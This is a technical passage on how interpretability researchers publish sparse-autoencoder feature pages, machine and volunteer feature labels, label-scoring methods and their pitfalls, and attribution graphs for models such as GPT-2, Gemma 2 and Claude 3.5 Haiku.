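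A list of a feature's ten most promoted tokens will be full even if the feature promotes few or none of them strongly. Bricken and colleagues found versions of the PLOS feature in two models that were active on almost the same tokens (a correlation of 0.98), yet their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both versions strongly promoted the full stop that follows "pone", and the rest of their weights were noise. A page should therefore also show a histogram of all the logit weights, so that readers can see whether the listed tokens stand out.

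A short list can also make a feature look narrower than it is. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, the list on the page for feature 89 in one layer of GPT-2 Small suggested that the feature promotes tokens made of a space and two capital letters, but the full distribution suggested that it promotes tokens in capitals generally. Another feature's page didn't make clear what the feature promotes until the researchers colored the histogram by whether each token begins with a space. It turned out to promote tokens that don't begin with one. A tool can easily offer such coloring for a few common classes of token.

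Logit weights also leave out a feature's effects through later layers. *Query Lens*, from 2026, adds these indirect effects and also looks at the inputs that activate a feature. It finds coherent sets of tokens for some features that would otherwise be uninterpretable. If a page shows a meaningless list of tokens for a feature in an early layer, the logit weights may have missed the feature's effect.

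### Measuring the effect by ablation

A publisher can also measure a feature's effect on actual text. Bricken and colleagues did this by subtracting the feature's contribution at every token, replacing x with x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ, then running the rest of the model. In the toy example, the base64 text has activations (3.5, 4.2), and removing the feature leaves (3.5, 4.2) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), which is the baseline. The subtraction leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't distort the measurement.

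Their browser marks the results in the example texts. An orange background shows where the feature is active. A blue underline shows a token that became less likely without the feature, and a red underline shows one that became more likely. The effect often appears after the activation. For example, if the feature is active on the second token and helps predict the third, the second token has an orange background and the third has a blue underline.

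In a model with many layers, ablation includes the indirect effects that logit weights leave out. But it requires another run of the model for each combination of feature and text, and Bricken and colleagues considered it too much computation to do this for every feature on every text. Publishers therefore usually have to pick some examples. If they pick only those with the strongest activations, the effects will look larger than is typical, so it makes sense to ablate a few examples from each activation range.

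### Search and a stable address

Readers need a way to find the right page among thousands. Anthropic's browser can sort features by measures such as their highest activation, or show them in random order. Neuronpedia can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels, or run a reader's text through a model and return the ones that match it best. Searching by label is fast but misses features that are labeled wrongly. Searching with a text avoids this problem but requires running a model.

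Like Microscope's neuron pages, feature pages need fixed addresses, but the address must also name the dictionary. In A/1/2357, the three parts identify the model, the dictionary and the feature. Without the dictionary, the address would no longer identify a single feature once the team trained another dictionary, because the same number would refer to an unrelated feature in each. On Neuronpedia, a small change to a page's address gives the same data in a form that programs can read, so other researchers can check thousands of pages at once.

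### Reading a real page

Neuronpedia's page for feature 5-res-jb/26 in GPT-2 Small shows how these parts work together. In the address, "jb" stands for Joseph Bloom, who trained the SAE, and "res" stands for the residual stream he trained it on, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The "5" means that the SAE reads this list just before layer 5, counting from zero, and "26" is the feature's number among the SAE's 24,576 features.

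The page has two machine-written labels at the top, "mentions of blog posts" and "references to blog posts and related content". Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems, because Neuronpedia's usual method gives the language model the top examples, and two models given similar examples can easily make the same mistake.

According to the page, its examples come from 24,576 passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The number of features is also 24,576, by coincidence. Blogs are common on the web, so these passages are a good place to find a blog feature, but they don't show what the feature does on computer code or legal documents.

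The feature has a density of 0.694%, meaning it activates on about one token in 144, or almost one per passage on average. That seems high for mentions of blog posts, even if each mention activates the feature on several tokens, so it would be sensible to check examples where it activates weakly before trusting the label.

The logit weights don't help much. The most promoted tokens include "Hector", "Mehran", "agers" and "belonging", with weights between 0.60 and 0.71, and the most suppressed include "ranch" and "Reviewer". None of these has an obvious link to blogs, but the label could still be right because it describes the input that activates the feature. Seven more layers process the feature's output before the model predicts a token, so the feature's main effect may well be indirect.

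Two other Neuronpedia pages have more informative lists. One, for a feature in another SAE, lists ten promoted tokens that are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with weights of up to 2.17. The other is for a feature labelled "documentation links and related topics", which promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". The tokens it suppresses include "documentation", which makes sense if the feature is active on a link to documentation and helps predict what comes next. Readers who expect the promoted words to repeat the label would wrongly reject the label.

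### Maps of features and their distortions

A map gives readers an overview and lets them find features they wouldn't have searched for. Bricken and colleagues made theirs with UMAP, a method that finds each feature's nearest neighbors and arranges the features on a plane so that neighbors stay close. They compared features by their directions, so two features are neighbors if they affect the neurons in similar ways. For example, the map places several base64 features together.

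Every such map has to distort some distances. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other, compared with 513 in the 512-dimensional space of that model's neurons. If a dictionary has even four equally unrelated features, a flat map must draw some of them closer together than others, and readers can easily mistake that difference for a fact about the model.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found such errors in a map of features from the Gemma 2 2B model. Two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbors in the original space, but the map distorted the distance between them. Their tool therefore puts a second diagram, a ball mapper graph, next to the map. The program chooses some features as centers and draws a ball around each, so that every feature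 is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a dot, and a line joins two dots if their balls share a feature. By default, the program shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. Features in the same dot are close in the original space, wherever the map puts them. One dot contained features for sugar, honey and bees, linking food with animals.

Yan and colleagues also argue against showing every feature at once. Users load a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool retrieves the features whose labels match. This makes the diagrams readable, but a feature with a wrong label may never appear. Yan and colleagues list their dependence on machine-written labels as a key limitation. They support the tool with examples but report no user study.

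*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for the same model, relies even more on labels. The tool's map positions features by the text of their labels instead of their directions, so features with similar descriptions appear close together even if the model uses them quite differently. Google PAIR's map of Gemma features also has machine-written names for its clusters. A map should show clearly whether closeness is based on directions or labels, since the two can look the same on screen.

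The tool gives readers a good way to catch bad labels. For each feature, it plots example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how well they match its label. Texts that activate the feature strongly but match the label poorly show what the label leaves out. For a feature labelled as references to plants, one such text used "plant" to mean a factory. A user then tested the feature on new text and concluded that it mainly responds to the word "plant" itself.

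Li and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 computer science students who all knew something about SAEs. The students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. They gave the map an average of 4.50 out of 5, and no part of the tool scored below 4.42. One student complained that the map didn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones well enough. The scores show that the students liked the tool, but the study didn't compare it with a plain list or an existing site, and it doesn't report how often they found the right feature.

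*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a survey of such maps, notes that user studies have been relatively rare and calls for larger studies in which people have specific goals. It also warns that users may read meaning into patterns that the method itself created.

A sortable table avoids these distortions. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool whose table has one row per feature. Each row shows how often the feature is active, how often the model makes mistakes on the texts that activate it, and small versions of the charts on the feature's page. Users can sort by error rate to find where a classifier fails, which a map of similar features would not allow. The researchers tried the tool with five PhD students to see how they used it and what to improve. That is too few people to show that a table works better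 than a map.

Until better studies exist, a map is safest when used for browsing. To show which features are really similar, each feature's page can list its nearest neighbors in the original space, as Neuronpedia's pages do.

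## Labelling features by machine and by volunteers

When readers search a tool for "blogs" or "base64", they usually search its labels. In most tools, a language model writes these labels from a prompt that contains much of the same evidence as the feature page. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which imitates Anthropic's method, gives the model 24 tokens around the peak activation, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. Another of its prompts, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives fewer instructions and relies on a stronger model. Neuronpedia has also found that a natural language autoencoder can sometimes label a feature from its direction alone.

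The tokens a feature promotes help with labelling when its inputs have no obvious pattern. In July 2024, EleutherAI described a feature that is active on various function words and punctuation marks. The labelling model, Llama 3 70B, could not produce a suitable label until it was given the tokens the feature promotes: "her", "she" and "herself".

### OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It published the labels and their scores, along with a viewer and the code. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. More than 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting.

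The scores come from a procedure called simulation scoring:

1. GPT-4 sees some texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a label.
2. A model sees only the label and a set of ten texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. Five of the texts are ones that activate the neuron most, and five are random.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all tokens.

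If a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". On two short texts, the numbers might be:

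| | The | 2000 | season | ended | The | 2001 | season | ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.65. If the second text didn't mention 2001, the model would predict zero for all of it, and the same wrong label would score a perfect 1. A text without 2001 is much more likely in practice, because if one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

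### The audit of the best-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the labels in OpenAI's open dataset in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6% of the release, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers took a random sample of 300 of them.

Their first test checks whether a neuron is active on everything its label describes and on nothing else. To look for inputs on which the neuron should be active but isn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each in a sentence. To look for the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fits the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

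On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fit its label (the precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated it fit the label (the recall). The combined measure, F1, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Among these 300 labels, a higher score from OpenAI's method wasn't associated with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still distinguish good labels from terrible ones.

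Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI said that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low recall may therefore come partly from weak activations that OpenAI never meant its labels to cover. But the same choice makes the precision result stronger evidence against the labels, since the neuron wasn't even weakly active on more than a third of the matching sentences.

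The second test checked whether the labelled neurons affect what the model writes. The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model write 2001 instead. Huang and colleagues built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 27% of the labels in the release. For each task they swapped the activations of between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or group of layers. They chose the neurons at random, by OpenAI's labels and scores, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

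Swapping neurons chosen by label changed the output about as often as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where labels worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons by their activations worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping every neuron. So some neurons did have a causal role, but choosing by label mostly missed them. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

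OpenAI had warned that its labels describe only the inputs that activate a neuron, not its effects. The audit shows how much this limitation matters for editing a model.

Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30% of the labels in the release contain the words "related to". One neuron is labelled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and readers can't tell whether it should activate on a question mark. Publishers can avoid some of this vagueness by having the labelling model name a few things that should not activate the feature.

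### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI introduced two scores that take less compute because they need only yes-or-no answers. For detection, a model is given a label and a few whole texts, and picks the texts in which it predicts the feature is active. For fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. The marked tokens activate the feature in some texts and are random in others.

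EleutherAI scored each label on 70 texts. For detection, 50 texts activated the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 were random texts that didn't. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%.

One of EleutherAI's examples is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The table gives the scores of four possible labels for this feature, assuming that each context makes up half of the activating texts, that none of the 20 random texts contains "stop", "don't" or "won't", and that the scoring model makes no mistakes. The third column shows the detection score when ten of the random texts are replaced with texts that use "stop" in other ways, such as "bus stop".

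| Label | Detection | Detection with "bus stop" texts | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The second label is too broad, but neither standard score shows this because random texts rarely include the near misses that would expose the problem. The last label picks out the right texts for the wrong reason, which only fuzzing detects. *DECODE* (2026) also notes that different scores can give conflicting results for the same label. A page that shows a score should therefore identify which score it is.

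Scoring models make mistakes. EleutherAI found that its model completely failed to recognise wrongly marked texts in fuzzing. It also asked a model to write ten texts to fit each label, and for a significant fraction of labels, none of the texts activated the feature. Writing new texts is a useful extra test because it doesn't depend on which texts the publisher collected.

Labels can also be too narrow, usually because the labelling model saw only the examples that activate the feature most strongly. If "don't stop" activates the feature more strongly than "won't stop", the top 20 examples may all contain "don't", and the third label in the table is then a reasonable summary of them. EleutherAI compared labels made from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples with labels made from the same number of random activating texts. The labels made from random texts scored better on GPT-2's features. Some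 of the gain is expected because the scoring texts also came from the whole range of activation strengths. But readers see weak activations too, so a label should cover that range. Asking the labelling model to reason step by step made labels vaguer.

### How much a score depends on the scoring

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings of features by score, which readers will assume put the easiest features to understand at the top, hold up when the scoring procedure changes. They scored about 250 features in each of two models and changed one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random sample of activating texts, the model that writes the labels, or the wording of the label. When they drew a new random sample from the same collection, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous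 ten about as much as expected by chance.

Average scores were much steadier than scores for single features. On one model, average detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, so an average can describe a whole dictionary fairly well even if the scores for single features are unreliable. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when the researchers only reworded the label, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

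Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different problem in fuzzing scores for 500 GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia. The activating texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Neuronpedia hadn't saved the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on this reconstruction and reached 0.969.

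The language models may not have used this shortcut. Only 16 texts per model could show whether they did, and on those the models rarely followed it. Still, a high score isn't evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label scores higher. Chen also cut texts at random points, which removes the clue, and used simulation scoring on 49 features. The average score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 after shuffling them among the features, so the real labels clearly carried information. Publishers can run the same check by shuffling their own labels and reporting both averages.

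### Labels for random networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the model never learned. Bricken and colleagues' label scores did distinguish their small trained model from the version with shuffled weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models, training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 features from each SAE.

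In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest model, which fits the earlier result. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the network had no consistent information about the text. Scores then fell to near chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received. An SAE can find a feature for the word "Tuesday" in such a network, and the label "Tuesday" will correctly predict when it is active. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude only that high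 label scores can't show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. A feature page can easily include the number of different tokens that activate the feature, which would help readers skip trivial features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model intact and made part of the SAE random. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, another let them move only slightly from those values, and a third used random encoder weights. These SAEs scored 0.87 on label quality, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The result is less damaging than it seems for the second version, in which the directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction at that limit has a learned component of length 0.6, which is enough to pick up a real concept. The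 results for the other two versions are harder to discount because their random parts were completely fixed.

These findings matter most to a team that wants to use label scores as evidence for a new kind of SAE. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests, the design of the SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports that the scores do a poor job of distinguishing between designs. An accurate label is still useful to someone who only wants to find a feature about Tuesdays, whether or not the feature is profound.

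### Neurons with several meanings

If a neuron responds to several different things, a single label has to be vague or incomplete. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives such neurons several labels. GPT-4o first writes a broad description from the texts that most activate a neuron, then splits it into separate conditions. A program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one label per group up to five times, guided by simulation scores. This gave an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two other models. Scores were about 0.05 to 0.10 higher with the rewriting than without it.

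The number of meanings is less certain than the gain. GPT-4o wrote the sentences in each group, so several wordings of one idea can count as several meanings. For example, one neuron's three labels are for the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These look more like one meaning at three levels of breadth. Liu and colleagues also studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than the rest.

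Tigges and colleagues reached a different conclusion in November 2026, though not in direct reply. They grouped a neuron's activations by which other neurons caused and used them, instead of by how a model describes the texts. Most neurons then had either one role or one far more important than the others. An AI agent wrote the labels after running experiments on the neuron, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a text. That accuracy is for telling activating texts from random ones, the same easy comparison on which the label "stop" scored 100% above.

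A vague label is less likely to pass their other test. They ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then filled in activations that a model had predicted from the label. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair. This test is closer to the causal test that the 2023 labels failed, and the result suggests that experiments produce better labels than a list of examples does.

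Both studies support letting a page hold more than one label. Shone and Dunlap's neuron that adds the name John would need at least one label for its inputs and another for its output. Each label should link to the texts it is based on, so that readers can judge whether two labels differ.

### The cost of machine labels

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from replacing simulation with detection or fuzzing, which reduced the input needed to score five texts from about 24,000 tokens to 778.

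Prices per token change often, so the token counts are more useful than the totals. One label takes about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens. For 1.5 million features, that makes 1,445 million input tokens and 45 million output tokens, which one can multiply by the current price of any model. Scoring takes 778 input and 12 output tokens for each batch of five texts, and EleutherAI's full set of 70 texts needs 14 batches. At three example prices, the totals for 1.5 million features are:

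| Price per million tokens (input / output) | One label each | One score each, from 70 texts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.15 / $0.60 | $240 | $2,600 |
| $1 / $5 | $1,700 | $17,600 |
| $3 / $15 | $5,000 | $52,800 |

The labelling figures in the first and last rows are close to EleutherAI's own for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring costs more than ten times as much as labelling, which isn't clear from the headline estimates. The $8,500 is roughly the price of one label and one batch of five scored texts per feature, far too few for a reliable score. A publisher who runs an open-weight model can cut the cost by processing the instructions once and reusing the result, since they are the same every time and make up 725 of the 778 input tokens.

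Labelling every feature and scoring a random sample is usually enough. At the highest prices in the table, scoring 1,000 features costs about $35, and scoring them again with shuffled labels costs another $35. The sample gives readers a fair average for the dictionary, which is what these scores measure best.

### Labels from volunteers

In the first version of Neuronpedia, visitors wrote explanations of neurons from GPT-2 Small, which the site displayed using OpenAI's data and code. This grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The hope was to use the best ones to train models that could explain neurons accurately.

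If half of the players' labels beat GPT-4's, players and GPT-4 were about equally good by this measure. That is impressive for volunteers in a game, but a language model scored the labels, and the audit of OpenAI's labels shows how much such scores can miss. The game was also small for the task, since 10,000 labels could cover at most 27% of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small, one of the smallest models that researchers study.

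Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024, though not because of low quality, and began hosting tools for researchers. Lin writes that the game served only one part of a specific research question, while the site could be useful to many more researchers.

In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced its neuron pages and 1.3 million "community explanations", 130 times as many as the game collected. Writing them by hand at one minute each would take about 21,700 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work, so language models probably wrote many of them. The word "community" leaves this unclear, because members can contribute machine-written labels as well as their own.

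Readers need to know who or what wrote a label because people and models make different mistakes. Neuronpedia's page for one Pythia feature gives the label "references to collective identity and personal experiences shared within a community context", with the labelling method and the model, GPT-4o mini, named directly below. A reader who doubts such a broad label can request a new one from another model and compare both with the examples on the page.

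## Publishing an attribution graph

Feature pages and labels describe features one at a time. To explain an output, readers also need to know which features contributed to it and how they influenced each other. An attribution graph shows this for one output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features. Each edge is an arrow from one node to another, with a number for how much the first node contributed to the second.

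Most public graphs follow a method that Anthropic released in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite part of a model as features, compute the edges and delete the weak ones. They then grouped similar features by hand.

### Transcoders and error nodes

An SAE can't provide the edges by itself. It finds features in a layer's activations, but an MLP block lies between those features and the next layer's. The block isn't linear, so the effect of one feature on its output depends on all the others. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block. It converts the block's input into a few active features and predicts the block's output as a sum of their directions.

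A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of a single block. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The predicted output of the block in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ aᵢ dᵢ(ℓ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ(ℓ) is the direction it writes to layer ℓ, and the sum covers all features in layer ℓ or earlier.

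Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features takes about 210 hours on one H100, a GPU common in data centres. One with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. A team that uses existing transcoders can skip this training.

The predictions are imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer research model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, even with 10 million features. For each prompt, the program therefore adds the difference between the real and predicted output of every block. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, and nobody can interpret them.

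The program also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and keeps them fixed. A graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why.

After these corrections, the rewritten model produces exactly the same output on the prompt as the original. The error nodes would make up any difference, however large, so this match isn't evidence that the graph is right.

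### The formula for an edge

Once the attention patterns and a few scaling factors are fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

- aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt.
- w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input.
- dₛ(ℓ) is the direction that the source writes to layer ℓ. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last one before the target's.
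- J(ℓ) is a table of numbers that describes how the fixed attention patterns and the residual stream carry a change at layer ℓ to the point where the target reads it.
- eₜ is the direction to which the target responds.

The edges into a feature add up to its input, and its activation equals that input if it is above a threshold. Input words and error nodes have edges too, computed in nearly the same way. A toy graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas might have these edges:

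| Target | Source | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | The word "Dallas" | 3 | 75% |
| Texas feature | Error node | 1 | 25% |
| "Say a capital" feature | The word "capital" | 2 | 100% |
| Output "Austin" | Texas feature | 4 × 1 = 4 | 40% |
| Output "Austin" | "Say a capital" feature | 2 × 2 = 4 | 40% |
| Output "Austin" | The word "Dallas" | 2 | 20% |

The Texas feature has an activation of 3 + 1 = 4. Ablating it should lower the score for "Austin" from 10 to 6.

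To find a node's total influence on the output, the program multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. "Dallas" has an influence of 20% directly and 75% × 40% = 30% through the Texas feature, so 50% in all. The word "capital" has 40% and the error node 25% × 40% = 10%. If S is the table of all the shares in a graph, the influence of every node on every other is

B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

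where I is the identity matrix and each power of S covers paths of one length. The shares use absolute values, so a feature that suppresses an output can rank as high as one that promotes it.

The same calculation gives the replacement score, a measure of the graph's quality. It is the fraction of the influence on the output that comes from the input words rather than from error nodes. In the toy graph, the score is 90%.

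### Pruning the graph

A raw graph is far too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, averages 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features and possibly millions of edges.

The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the strongest until they account for 80% of the total. It then does the same for the remaining edges, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, to show what the node threshold changes:

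| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes shown in the graph, so deleting nodes lowers it. It is less strict than the replacement score because partial explanations count toward it. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default pruning thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. A publisher should state the threshold with the graph, and ideally let readers change it, since a node that is missing at 80% may well appear at 95%.

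### From a raw graph to a readable diagram

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

After pruning, the researchers read the pages of the remaining features, gave them short names, and put those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. One feature responds to text about law and government in Texas, but they put it in the "Texas" group because the legal part of its meaning doesn't matter for this prompt. They then drew arrows between the groups. In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "Austin". The graph also has edges straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model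 appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Readers can see an author's choices in more detail in an open version of the same example. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B and linked to a graph on Neuronpedia. The link's address records everything they selected. They kept 26 nodes: the output, three input words and 22 features. They put 19 of the features into five groups:

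| Group | Features | Token on which they are active |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 5 | capital |
| "state" | 2 | state |
| "Texas" | 6 | Dallas |
| "preposition followed by place name" | 2 | is |
| "capital cities / say a capital city" | 4 | is |

Another author could reasonably have drawn a different diagram. Feature 15589 in layer 20 is in the Texas group where it is active on "Dallas" but is ungrouped where it is active on "is". The link also uses a pruning threshold of 0.6, which is stricter than Anthropic's default. The group names involve judgment too. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that feature 5943 in layer 21, a member of the last group, has the machine-written label "cities" on Neuronpedia. An older labelling method had described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. The group name "say a capital city" is more specific than either label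 and makes the two-step explanation look neater.

The link probably doesn't show the graph that the text describes. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, which is tens of thousands per layer, but every feature number in the link is below 16,000. Those numbers are consistent with an older set of per-layer transcoders that have about 16,000 features each. A publisher can prevent this confusion by naming the transcoder next to the graph.

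Authors also decide what to leave out. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely exactly when it is the probable next word, and they aren't sure what the feature is for. Many other features do something obvious, such as detecting that a prompt is about mathematics, and authors usually omit these "boring" features even though the model depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and publish the full graphs next to them.

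Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. Reading a graph gets faster with practice, and according to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours.

### Testing the diagram

A graph describes the rewritten model, so researchers still have to test it on the original. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the feature names and groups first, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

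The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much better evidence for the graph than the drop in the Texas features. In this kind of experiment, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether effects further along the chain also match it.

They also tested whether graphs for their 18-layer model predict the effects of ablation in general. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the ablation but much worse after many layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

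### Closed and open releases

Anthropic's first graphs were for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights it doesn't publish. Readers can explore these graphs and regroup the nodes, but they can't rerun them. On 29 May 2025, it released an open-source library called circuit-tracer, along with an interface on Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits participants in the company's Fellows program with the library and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, with the interface. The two releases allow very different checks:

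| What a reader wants to know | Graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Graphs for a supported open model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diagram a fair simplification? | Can compare it with the full graph | Can compare it with the full graph |
| Does another wording of the prompt give a similar graph? | Only if Anthropic published one | Can trace the new wording |
| Does suppressing a group have the predicted effect? | Has to rely on the published result | Can run the test |
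| How often does the method fail? | Has to rely on Anthropic's estimate | Can trace a random set of prompts |

Neuronpedia's users can type in a prompt and get a graph with its own link within seconds. By August 2025, they had made more than 7,000 graphs. The site began with Gemma 2 2B and added Qwen3 4B that month, with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. People who can program can do more by using the library directly, which works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B needs a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

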